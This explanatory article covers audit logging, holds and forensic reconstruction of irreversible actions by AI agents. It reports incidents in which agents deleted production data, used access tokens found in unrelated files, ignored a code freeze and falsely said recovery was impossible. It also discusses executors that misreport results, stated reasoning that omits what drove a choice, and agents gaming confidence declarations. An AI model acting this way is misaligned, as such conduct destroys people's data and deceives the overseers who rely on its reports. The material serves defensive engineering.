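Databases delay irreversible changes with two-phase commit. In the first phase, each participant does everything that could fail, saves its work and confirms that it can commit. If all of them confirm, the coordinator tells them to commit. A participant can't back out after confirming, so a coordinator that crashes midway can send the remaining commit messages after it restarts.

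A payment company and a storage service that haven't promised to complete an action later can each refuse at the last moment. Checking with both beforehand isn't enough, because either answer can change afterward. Mohammadi and colleagues note that ordinary web interfaces, email servers and file systems don't offer this kind of promise. Providers have a reason not to offer it, since they might have to keep money or stock reserved while they wait for a customer's crashed harness. If Atomix releases one action but a later one keeps failing, it stops after a limited number of retries and records which actions went out and which failed.

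If every provider but one offers holds, a company can come closer to making several actions all take effect or all fail. The harness places the holds and then carries out the one action that can't be held. If that action succeeds, the harness confirms the holds, and if it fails, the harness lets them expire. The remaining risk is that a hold expires before the harness confirms it, so a restarted process should check whether the unheld action succeeded and, if it did, confirm any remaining holds before starting new work.

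### When the agent can't wait

An outbox doesn't work if the agent needs the real reply to decide what to do next. Sometimes the harness can work around this. For example, if the confirmation email must include the refund number, the agent can leave a blank for the harness to fill in after the refund.

A negotiation has no such workaround, because only a real offer gets a real reply. A quote would reveal a supplier's asking price, but not how the supplier would respond to a lower offer. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that in such cases the best available guarantee may be to compensate afterward.

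The harness can still limit what each offer commits the company to. It can give the offer an expiry date, state in it that the deal needs a manager's approval, and keep the final acceptance in the outbox until the manager approves.

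## How do investigators reconstruct an interrupted action?

If nobody delayed an action or copied what it would destroy, people may have to work out afterward what the agent did. Suppose the harness fails during the deletion in the account example after 3,240 of the 5,000 files are gone, but nobody knows that number. A restarted harness only has to decide what to do next, while investigators also want to know what the company lost, what it can recover and how the mistake began.

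### From the log to the findings

Investigators should start by copying the log and the agent's conversation before anyone restarts the harness, because a restarted harness may add entries or close off a broken line. Restoring data can also destroy evidence. Replit, a platform for building software with an AI agent, lets users return a project to an earlier checkpoint. According to documentation quoted by the news site The Stack, this also discards the conversation with the agent. The company should also revoke the old process's credential at this stage, so that the process can't delete more files during the investigation.

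Next they list every intent without an outcome. In this log, the refund has an intent and an outcome, the deletion has only an intent and a dispatch mark, and the email has no entry. The crash therefore happened after the deletion was marked as dispatched and before its outcome was recorded.

Then they collect the provider's records. The storage service can list the files that remain and, if the company turned on request logging, show when each deletion arrived and which credential it used. These records are easy to misread. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a post on the support forum of the cloud host Railway, the user meirelon saw that deleted storage volumes were still listed and reported that the deletions were failing. Railway had queued the volumes for permanent removal after 48 hours, and meirelon had kept repeating deletions that had already worked.

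The provider may also hold copies that its customers can't see, so it's worth contacting its support team early. Fortune (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, erased a live website with years of course data after a setup mistake on engineer Alexey Grigorev's new laptop. Grigorev got the data back with help from AWS support.

Investigators then match the provider's records to operations in the agent's log. A refund request can carry an idempotency key that links the two, but a delete request may have no field for one. In that case, investigators can compare file names, versions, times and credentials. This works well if the agent has its own credential, but if it shares one with a colleague's cleanup script, the storage service's log may not show which of them deleted a file.

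A dispute from March 2026 involved the same difficulty. *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) describes a project in which something discarded a developer's uncommitted changes every ten minutes. Git had recorded more than 95 of these resets, and Bob blamed Claude Code itself. A Hacker News commenter who had investigated replied that Claude Code contains no command that does this, and that the developer had probably scheduled a repeating task. Git's entries fit both explanations. Intent records naming the task and the person who requested it would probably have settled the dispute.

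The damage is the difference between what the company authorized and what happened. If the customer did ask to close the account, the 3,240 deletions aren't damage, and the harness can delete the other 1,760 files. A missing file that nobody meant to delete would be damage, but investigators can't find it from the list of intended deletions. They need the provider's request log or an earlier inventory of the storage account.

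Finally, investigators mark each finding as proved, inferred or unknown. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a similar scheme to trace how errors spread through an agent's run, marking each link as observed, supported by an intervention or hypothesized. The table applies the investigators' three marks to the deletion, assuming that the harness saved a list of the files and the company has no request log.

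| Finding | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The refund went through | Refund number in the outcome record | Proved |
| 3,240 files on the list are gone | The saved list, compared with two listings taken some minutes apart | Proved |
| The agent deleted all 3,240 | Nobody else had a reason to delete them | Inferred |
| No other file is missing | None, without an earlier inventory | Unknown |
| Why the harness died | None; the log ends at the dispatch mark | Unknown |

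A request log showing 3,240 deletions under the agent's own credential would turn the inference into proof.

### How many files remain in doubt

How much investigators can reconstruct depends on what the harness saved before it acted. The table compares three choices for the same crash. In the second, the harness works in batches of 100 files. For each batch, it writes an intent that names the files, deletes them, and then writes an outcome. At the time of the crash, it had finished 32 batches and deleted 40 files from the 33rd.

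| What the harness saved | In doubt from the log alone | In doubt after checking the storage service |
|---|---|---|
| One record: "delete everything in folder 8812" | All 5,000 files, with no names | The names of the missing files |
| One record for each batch of 100 | 100 files | None |
| One record with a list of all 5,000 files and their versions | All 5,000 files, with names | None |

With the vague record, investigators can see 1,760 files in the folder but can't tell what used to be there. Even with a saved total of 5,000, they could work out the number of missing files only if nobody else had uploaded or removed any since.

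The saved list is enough if investigators can query the storage service. If they can't, for example during an outage, batch records are more useful because they leave only 100 files in doubt. But the log doesn't name the 1,700 files in the batches that hadn't started, so the harness still needs the full list to resume the job safely.

None of these records contains the files, so without a backup the company can only ask the customer or other people for copies.

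If the company had a copy of the folder from a week earlier, investigators could use the saved list to identify which missing files to restore and which were too new to be in the copy. Batch records would let them do the same for the 33 batches that had begun. With only the single vague record, they would have to compare the old copy with the current folder, and they would miss any deleted file that had been created after the copy was made.

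### A deletion that stopped midway

The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* describes a real case much like this. On 19 July 2026, Claude Code was clearing an application cache on the computer of Udaya Kumar P L, who directs a heritage project at the Mythic Society in Bengaluru. The agent's command should have inserted the name of each cache folder, but a quoting mistake left the name blank, so the command started deleting everything from the top of the file system, including files on connected Windows drives.

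The agent noticed and tried to stop the process, but Claude Code's safety filter blocked the attempt twice. The deletion ran for about four minutes, until Udaya shut the system down by hand. The society lost about 15% of its archive, including the only photographs of some sites.

An intent record containing the command as the model wrote it would have looked like a harmless cache cleanup. Investigators would have needed the command as the shell expanded it or, better, a list of the files to be deleted. Even that list would not have helped recover the files. Recovery software found their names, but the solid-state drive had already erased their contents.

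The blog is a single source that draws on Udaya's own report, and one of its claims doesn't fit the evidence it prints. It says the agent had administrator rights, but the command ran under the web server's own account. Readers can check the blank folder name themselves because the blog prints the full command.

### The PocketOS database

Three more widely reported deletions ran to the end without crashing, so a list of intents without outcomes would have been empty. The hard part for investigators was establishing how much had been deleted and whether it could be recovered.

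On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Railway hosted the database. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane, 2026), PocketOS founder Jer Crane explains that the agent ran into a credential problem in a test environment, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Railway's account, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, includes the same command but no duration.

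Both sides agree on what the agent sent, but they disagreed about the backups, where the marks from the procedure would have helped. The table shows what Crane believed the day after the deletion.

| Belief on 25 April | Basis | Mark it deserved |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's request deleted the volume | The command, and the missing data | Proved |
| The backups on that volume are gone | Railway's documentation | Inferred |
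| The newest recoverable backup is three months old | What PocketOS could find itself | Inferred |
| The agent thought it was deleting only test data | The agent's explanation | Unknown |

The two inferences about backups were wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Crane posted on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that the request had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, though Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy it used for the recovery.

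Crane had reason to be pessimistic. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told another customer that the same request deletes a volume immediately and permanently. While waiting for an answer, Crane restored the three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails. These records partly replaced the database, and they show why investigators should also check records held outside the provider that lost the data.

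An intent record would have added little about the request, but it could have shown what the agent had checked about the volume, who had approved the deletion, and that no before-image existed. Those fields would probably have been empty, which is useful evidence about how the mistake began. The record would not have stopped the deletion, because the token gave access to the whole account and Railway's interface carried out deletions immediately. Railway has since changed the interface to keep deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours, which would have helped PocketOS far more than a better log.

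### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on a Windows computer. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) explains that the developer had asked the agent to test fixes in a copy of the project, called a mirror, and to leave the original alone. Ten such tasks had gone well, but for the eleventh the agent had to rebuild the mirror and wrote its own script to clear out the old one.

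The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that point to a location elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the script logged 55,550 deletions. The developer attributed 7,332 of them to the old mirror and the remaining 48,218 to the live project.

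The total comes from the script's log, but the split depends on the developer's analysis. Nobody has independently confirmed the loss, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* notes that the developer's Reddit post has since disappeared. By the procedure's standard, the figure of 48,218 files is an inference from one person's detailed and plausible account.

An intent record could have helped most in this case, if it had listed the files by their real locations. Paths inside the mirror would have looked correct, because every junction appears there as an ordinary folder. With real locations, investigators could have separated the two groups file by file instead of relying on subtraction. A separate check that compared the list with the mirror's boundary could even have stopped the script before it ran.

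The list would not have restored the files. Git's index survived the deletion, so the developer could still see the names of thousands of tracked files, but their stored contents and history were gone, and the developer had no current copy in a remote repository. A harness that had saved before-images outside the project could have restored the files.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. It then told him that a rollback wouldn't work. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent said it had destroyed every version of the database, but that the rollback worked.

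The agent's claim that a rollback could not restore the database was easy to check. Replit's documentation, as The Stack quotes it, lists database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Vanlightly points out, in a post about cleaning up after AI mistakes, that Lemkin learned the rollback worked by trying it against the agent's advice.

Reports differ on who recovered the data. Fortune credits Lemkin, while a Fast Company article quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. These may be two descriptions of the same rollback. Lemkin published neither the exact prompts nor the full session, as The Stack notes, so outsiders can't check which command ran or what the agent had seen before the deletion.

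An intent record would have shown that command, its time and the lack of approval. If its before-image field had linked to the last checkpoint, the record would also have immediately contradicted the agent's claim about recovery. It would not have enforced the freeze, which was only an instruction to the model. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on one can't reach the other.

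### The agent's own explanation

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, and it replied with a list of the rules it had broken. Crane presents this reply as a written confession, but a model composes such an answer afterward, from whatever remains of the conversation and from the wording of the question. Investigators should treat the answer as a claim and separate the parts they can check from the parts they can't.

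The agent wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation before deleting the volume. Investigators can check this in the session log, because opening a page is a tool call. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. What led the model to send the request remains unknown, because no log entry made after the event can prove it. Abdelwahab's statement that the agent considered deletion a reasonable step toward a fix can't be proved from such entries either. Reasons that the harness saved before the action would be somewhat better evidence, since later questions couldn't have shaped them, but the model would still have written them.

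An agent's account is most useful when it points to something others can read. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation Claude gave after Claude Code had deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. In it, Claude identified the command in the user's log and the stray symbol at the end that stood for the home folder. Anyone with the log could check this, whether or not the model remembered the deletion.

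Investigators should also check whether the agent wrote the message. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a text scan of 58 failed runs from one collection found that 26 had ended when a provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. The harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. People who had earlier labeled these failures blamed a different agent in most cases.

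In the same study, 72% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Investigators should therefore start reading the log well before the deletion and not rely on the agent to select the relevant part.

Investigators need to check the agent's statements about recovery most quickly, because people act on them. If Lemkin had believed the data was gone, he might have rebuilt the database by hand or let the checkpoints expire. It's safer to save the log, ask the provider which copies exist and try a restore in a separate environment before anyone marks the data as lost.

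## How far can the record itself be trusted?

Recovery and investigation both start from the log, so an error in the log can lead people to the wrong next step. An action may have no entry, someone may have changed an entry, an entry may differ from what the harness sent, or the reasons the agent gave may be false. A defense against one of these problems usually does little about the others.

### Is the log complete?

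A log is complete if it has an intent record for every action that reached a provider. A restarted harness relies on completeness because it treats a refund without an intent record as unsent.

Suppose an employee tested the connection to the payment company a year ago and left a working API key in a settings file. The refund tool now returns an error, so the agent finds the key and calls the payment company from a shell command. The customer gets 120 euros, but the log has no intent for the refund. If the harness then crashes, the next process refunds the customer again. The idempotency key doesn't prevent this because the agent's request didn't include it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also used a token it had found in an unrelated file.

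To prevent unrecorded operations, every route to the provider has to pass through the component that writes the record. *KedgeFlow* lists the routes a company has to find and restrict, including direct interfaces, shell credentials, remote sessions, administrators' programs, helper agents and tokens that one process inherits from another. The most reliable method is to give the recording component the only working credential, so that the provider rejects requests from anywhere else. If any other key still works, operations can bypass the record, however carefully the harness records its own calls.

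A hook inside the agent's program is weaker because it sees only the calls that pass through that program. Balakrishnan and colleagues connect LogAct to Claude Code through such hooks and call this a bare minimum integration.

KedgeFlow tests three ways around its gateway, all on one computer with a simulated target. No test of a gateway can show that a company has found all its old keys. The company can look for gaps by checking that every refund on the payment provider's list has an intent record. If a refund has none, an employee may have made it manually, or a route around the gateway may still be open. If the provider shows which key was used for each request, the company can identify any leftover key.

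### Has anyone changed it?

An append-only store accepts new entries but offers no operation for editing or deleting old ones. This protects the log from an agent that can reach it only through that store, but not from someone who controls the disk or database underneath. Zhang acknowledges that in Agent libOS, an administrator with direct access to the database can alter the evidence.

A hash chain makes such changes visible. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so the entries depend on one another. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented and shortened hashes:

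| Entry | Contents | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intent: refund 120 euros on P-301 | None | 4f1a |
| 2 | Outcome: refund succeeded | 4f1a | 9c07 |
| 3 | Intent: delete the 5,000 listed files | 9c07 | e2b8 |

Suppose someone changes 120 to 20 in the first entry. Its hash becomes, say, 71d3, but the second entry still contains 4f1a, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will see the mismatch. To hide the edit, the person has to put 71d3 into the second entry, which changes that entry's hash, and then update the third entry to match. The repaired chain is consistent, but it no longer ends in e2b8. The company can detect the change only if it kept a copy of e2b8 somewhere the person couldn't reach.

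| What happens | Does the chain alone reveal it? | Does the chain reveal it with a copy of e2b8 kept elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits entry 1 and nothing else | Yes | Yes |
| Someone removes entry 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Someone edits entry 1 and recalculates every hash | No | Yes |
| Someone removes entry 3 | No | Yes |
| The agent sends a refund without making an entry | No | No |
| The harness writes a false entry | No | No |

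The last two rows list the most important limits. A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones, and it can't reveal that an entry was never made.

The outside copy covers only the entries that existed when the company made it. A company that copies the latest hash once a day could lose most of a day's entries without noticing. Copying the hash after every intent for an irreversible action adds one small write each time and lets the company detect most of those losses.

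*L3M* keeps its log in Git, which chains the entries automatically because each commit's identifier is a hash that covers the previous commit. Someone who can overwrite the branch could still replace the log with a different history, so the log also needs an outside copy.

Restoring a log from an old backup has the same effect as deleting its newest entries, and the chain still passes every check. In KedgeFlow, a restore would also make a used approval look unused, so the guarantee that each approval works only once depends on nobody restoring an old backup.

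### Who can write to it?

A stronger defense is to have a separate process write the log, under an account that the agent's tools can't use. Otherwise a careless cleanup command could delete the log, just as it could delete backup copies.

L3M keeps the log outside the folders where the agent works, and only the harness can write to it. This follows from a broader rule in L3M that whoever can cause an effect must not also be able to authorize it. For example, an agent may edit a build script but can run it only after a person has approved it. The approval is a hash of the exact text the person read, so any later edit invalidates it.

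LogAct's executor, which runs the model's code, can't add votes or commits. But in most of Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiments, it ran alongside the driver, which writes the intentions, so code that took over the executor might have been able to interfere with the intentions. Of their three versions, only LogClaw, which they built from scratch, can separate the executor from the driver.

The writer can also sign each entry with a secret key that the agent doesn't have. Anyone can then check that the entry came from the writer, and someone who rewrites the chain without the key can't produce valid signatures. As KedgeFlow's designers point out, a signature shows who made a statement but not whether it is true.

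### Does it match what was sent?

LogAct's voters can approve a harmful action by mistake. According to Balakrishnan and colleagues, the consequences depend on what the action changes. If it changes only the outside world, the log remains accurate, so investigators can see which harmful action ran. If it changes the voters, later approvals become worthless, but the log still matches what the executor does.

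The third possibility is that the action changes the executor itself, so that it does one thing and reports another. The intentions and votes in the log still look normal, but the results are false. Separate permissions can't prevent this because the executor has to be able to write results, and a hash chain preserves false results just as it preserves true ones.

Balakrishnan and colleagues say that in principle someone can catch this by comparing the log with the outside world. For a refund, the payment company's list provides the comparison:

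| Intent record | Outcome record | Payment company's list | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 euros | Succeeded | 120 euros | The log is accurate |
| 120 euros | Succeeded | Nothing | The report is false, or the list is out of date |
| 120 euros | Succeeded | 1,200 euros | Something changed the request after the harness logged it |
| 120 euros | Failed | 120 euros | The report is wrong, or an employee paid by hand |

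A process separate from the executor must make this comparison, because the executor could misreport the list as easily as it misreported the refund. The separate process needs its own read-only credential and its own connection to the payment company.

KedgeFlow makes the comparison easier by sending a hash of the signed permission with the attempt's identity. Its simulated target returns both in a receipt with the result. KedgeFlow doesn't treat a tool's ordinary report of completion as proof that a change took place.

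A provider's records can be wrong too. Zhang notes that a complete set of evidence doesn't prove the provider was honest. For a large payment, the company could also ask the customer or check its own bank statement. Some actions leave no provider record. If a script changes files on the agent's own computer, the best available check is to compare file listings from before and after it runs, made by a process the script can't influence.

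### Are the stated reasons true?

Sato's Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) has an agent state its reasons before each step. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, and not an adopted standard.

For the refund, the agent would send a declaration with its request. The declaration contains a goal ("close account 8812"), a type of reasoning (such as following a rule, following an instruction or drawing an inference), a short explanation, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a statement of whether a person should decide. A separate governing component checks the declaration's form, signs it and saves it before applying the company's rules and letting the action run. It then saves the result.

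The June 2026 draft claims that this order makes it "structurally impossible" to invent the reasons afterward. That is true in the narrow sense that, if the component works as described, nobody can add a reason after seeing how the refund turned out.

But the claim covers only reasons written after the action. A model may decide on a refund first and then write a reason to justify it, and the declaration would still arrive before the money moved. The guarantee is also weaker in the draft's simplest version, where the governing component is a library inside the agent's environment and the application can manage the signing key. Anyone who controls that environment might be able to sign a reason later and backdate it. The draft's stricter versions put the component in a separate process or in protected hardware.

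The declaration can also be false from the start. Sato acknowledges in the security section that it records the agent's intent without verifying it, and that a compromised agent may misstate its reasoning.

An agent can give wrong reasons even when it hasn't been compromised. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The models wrote this reasoning before they gave their answers, just as an agent would write an IDP declaration before its action, but the reasoning was still often incomplete.

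The same researchers trained a model in settings where it could earn reward by exploiting incorrect hints. It learned to do so on more than 99% of the questions, but in most of the settings it mentioned the hints in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked afterward how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school. The explanation was plausible, but the model hadn't used that method.

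These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, and none involved refunds or IDP declarations, so their percentages don't carry over to current agents. The experiments do show that a fluent, sensible stated reason can leave out what determined the choice.

The draft may also give agents a motive to declare whatever gets an action approved. Its example rules let an agent make a payment only if it gives an instruction as its basis, and close a booking only if its confidence is at least 0.8. The agent learns when a rule blocks its action and may try again with a different declaration. After several tries, it could find that "instruction" and 0.9 get the payment through, whether or not they are accurate. The draft's main safeguard is to count denials, so that a company can require a person to decide after, for example, three. Sato's next version, from 30 June, adds a warning about agents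 that inflate their confidence.

Two details of the draft could mislead investigators. First, simple agents may leave out their reasons, and the component then fills in a confidence of 0.5 that no agent stated. It marks the entry as a reduced declaration, but readers could miss the mark. Second, the automatic check that an agent did what it declared compares only the name of the action. If an agent declares a refund to correct a 120-euro overcharge and then refunds 1,200 euros, the check passes. The exact arguments in an intent record are much better evidence in such a case.

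The most useful reasons in a record are those that others can check, as with explanations an agent gives afterward. The draft requires an agent that cites an instruction to name its source, so an investigator can check with that source, for example employee 17.

### What does EU law require?

Sato presents the IDP as a way to comply with Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which deals with record-keeping and applies only to high-risk AI systems. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 12 probably doesn't apply to an agent that only closes accounts and pays refunds, but it likely applies to one that decides who gets credit.

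The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that help the system's supplier and the organizations using it to monitor how it works.

The article doesn't require a record before the action, and it doesn't mention tamper evidence or the system's reasons. A log written after each action could therefore satisfy the wording, even though it may omit an interrupted refund. A regulator might object that such a gap defeats the article's aim of traceability. The text doesn't settle this, but the guidelines that the Act requires the Commission to publish on this group of requirements could.

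Sato's draft overstates one part of the article by describing a minimum list of log contents, including the period of use and the data involved, for all high-risk systems. The Commission's text sets such a list only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

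Article 12 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended the AI Act in July. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterward, except that suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.
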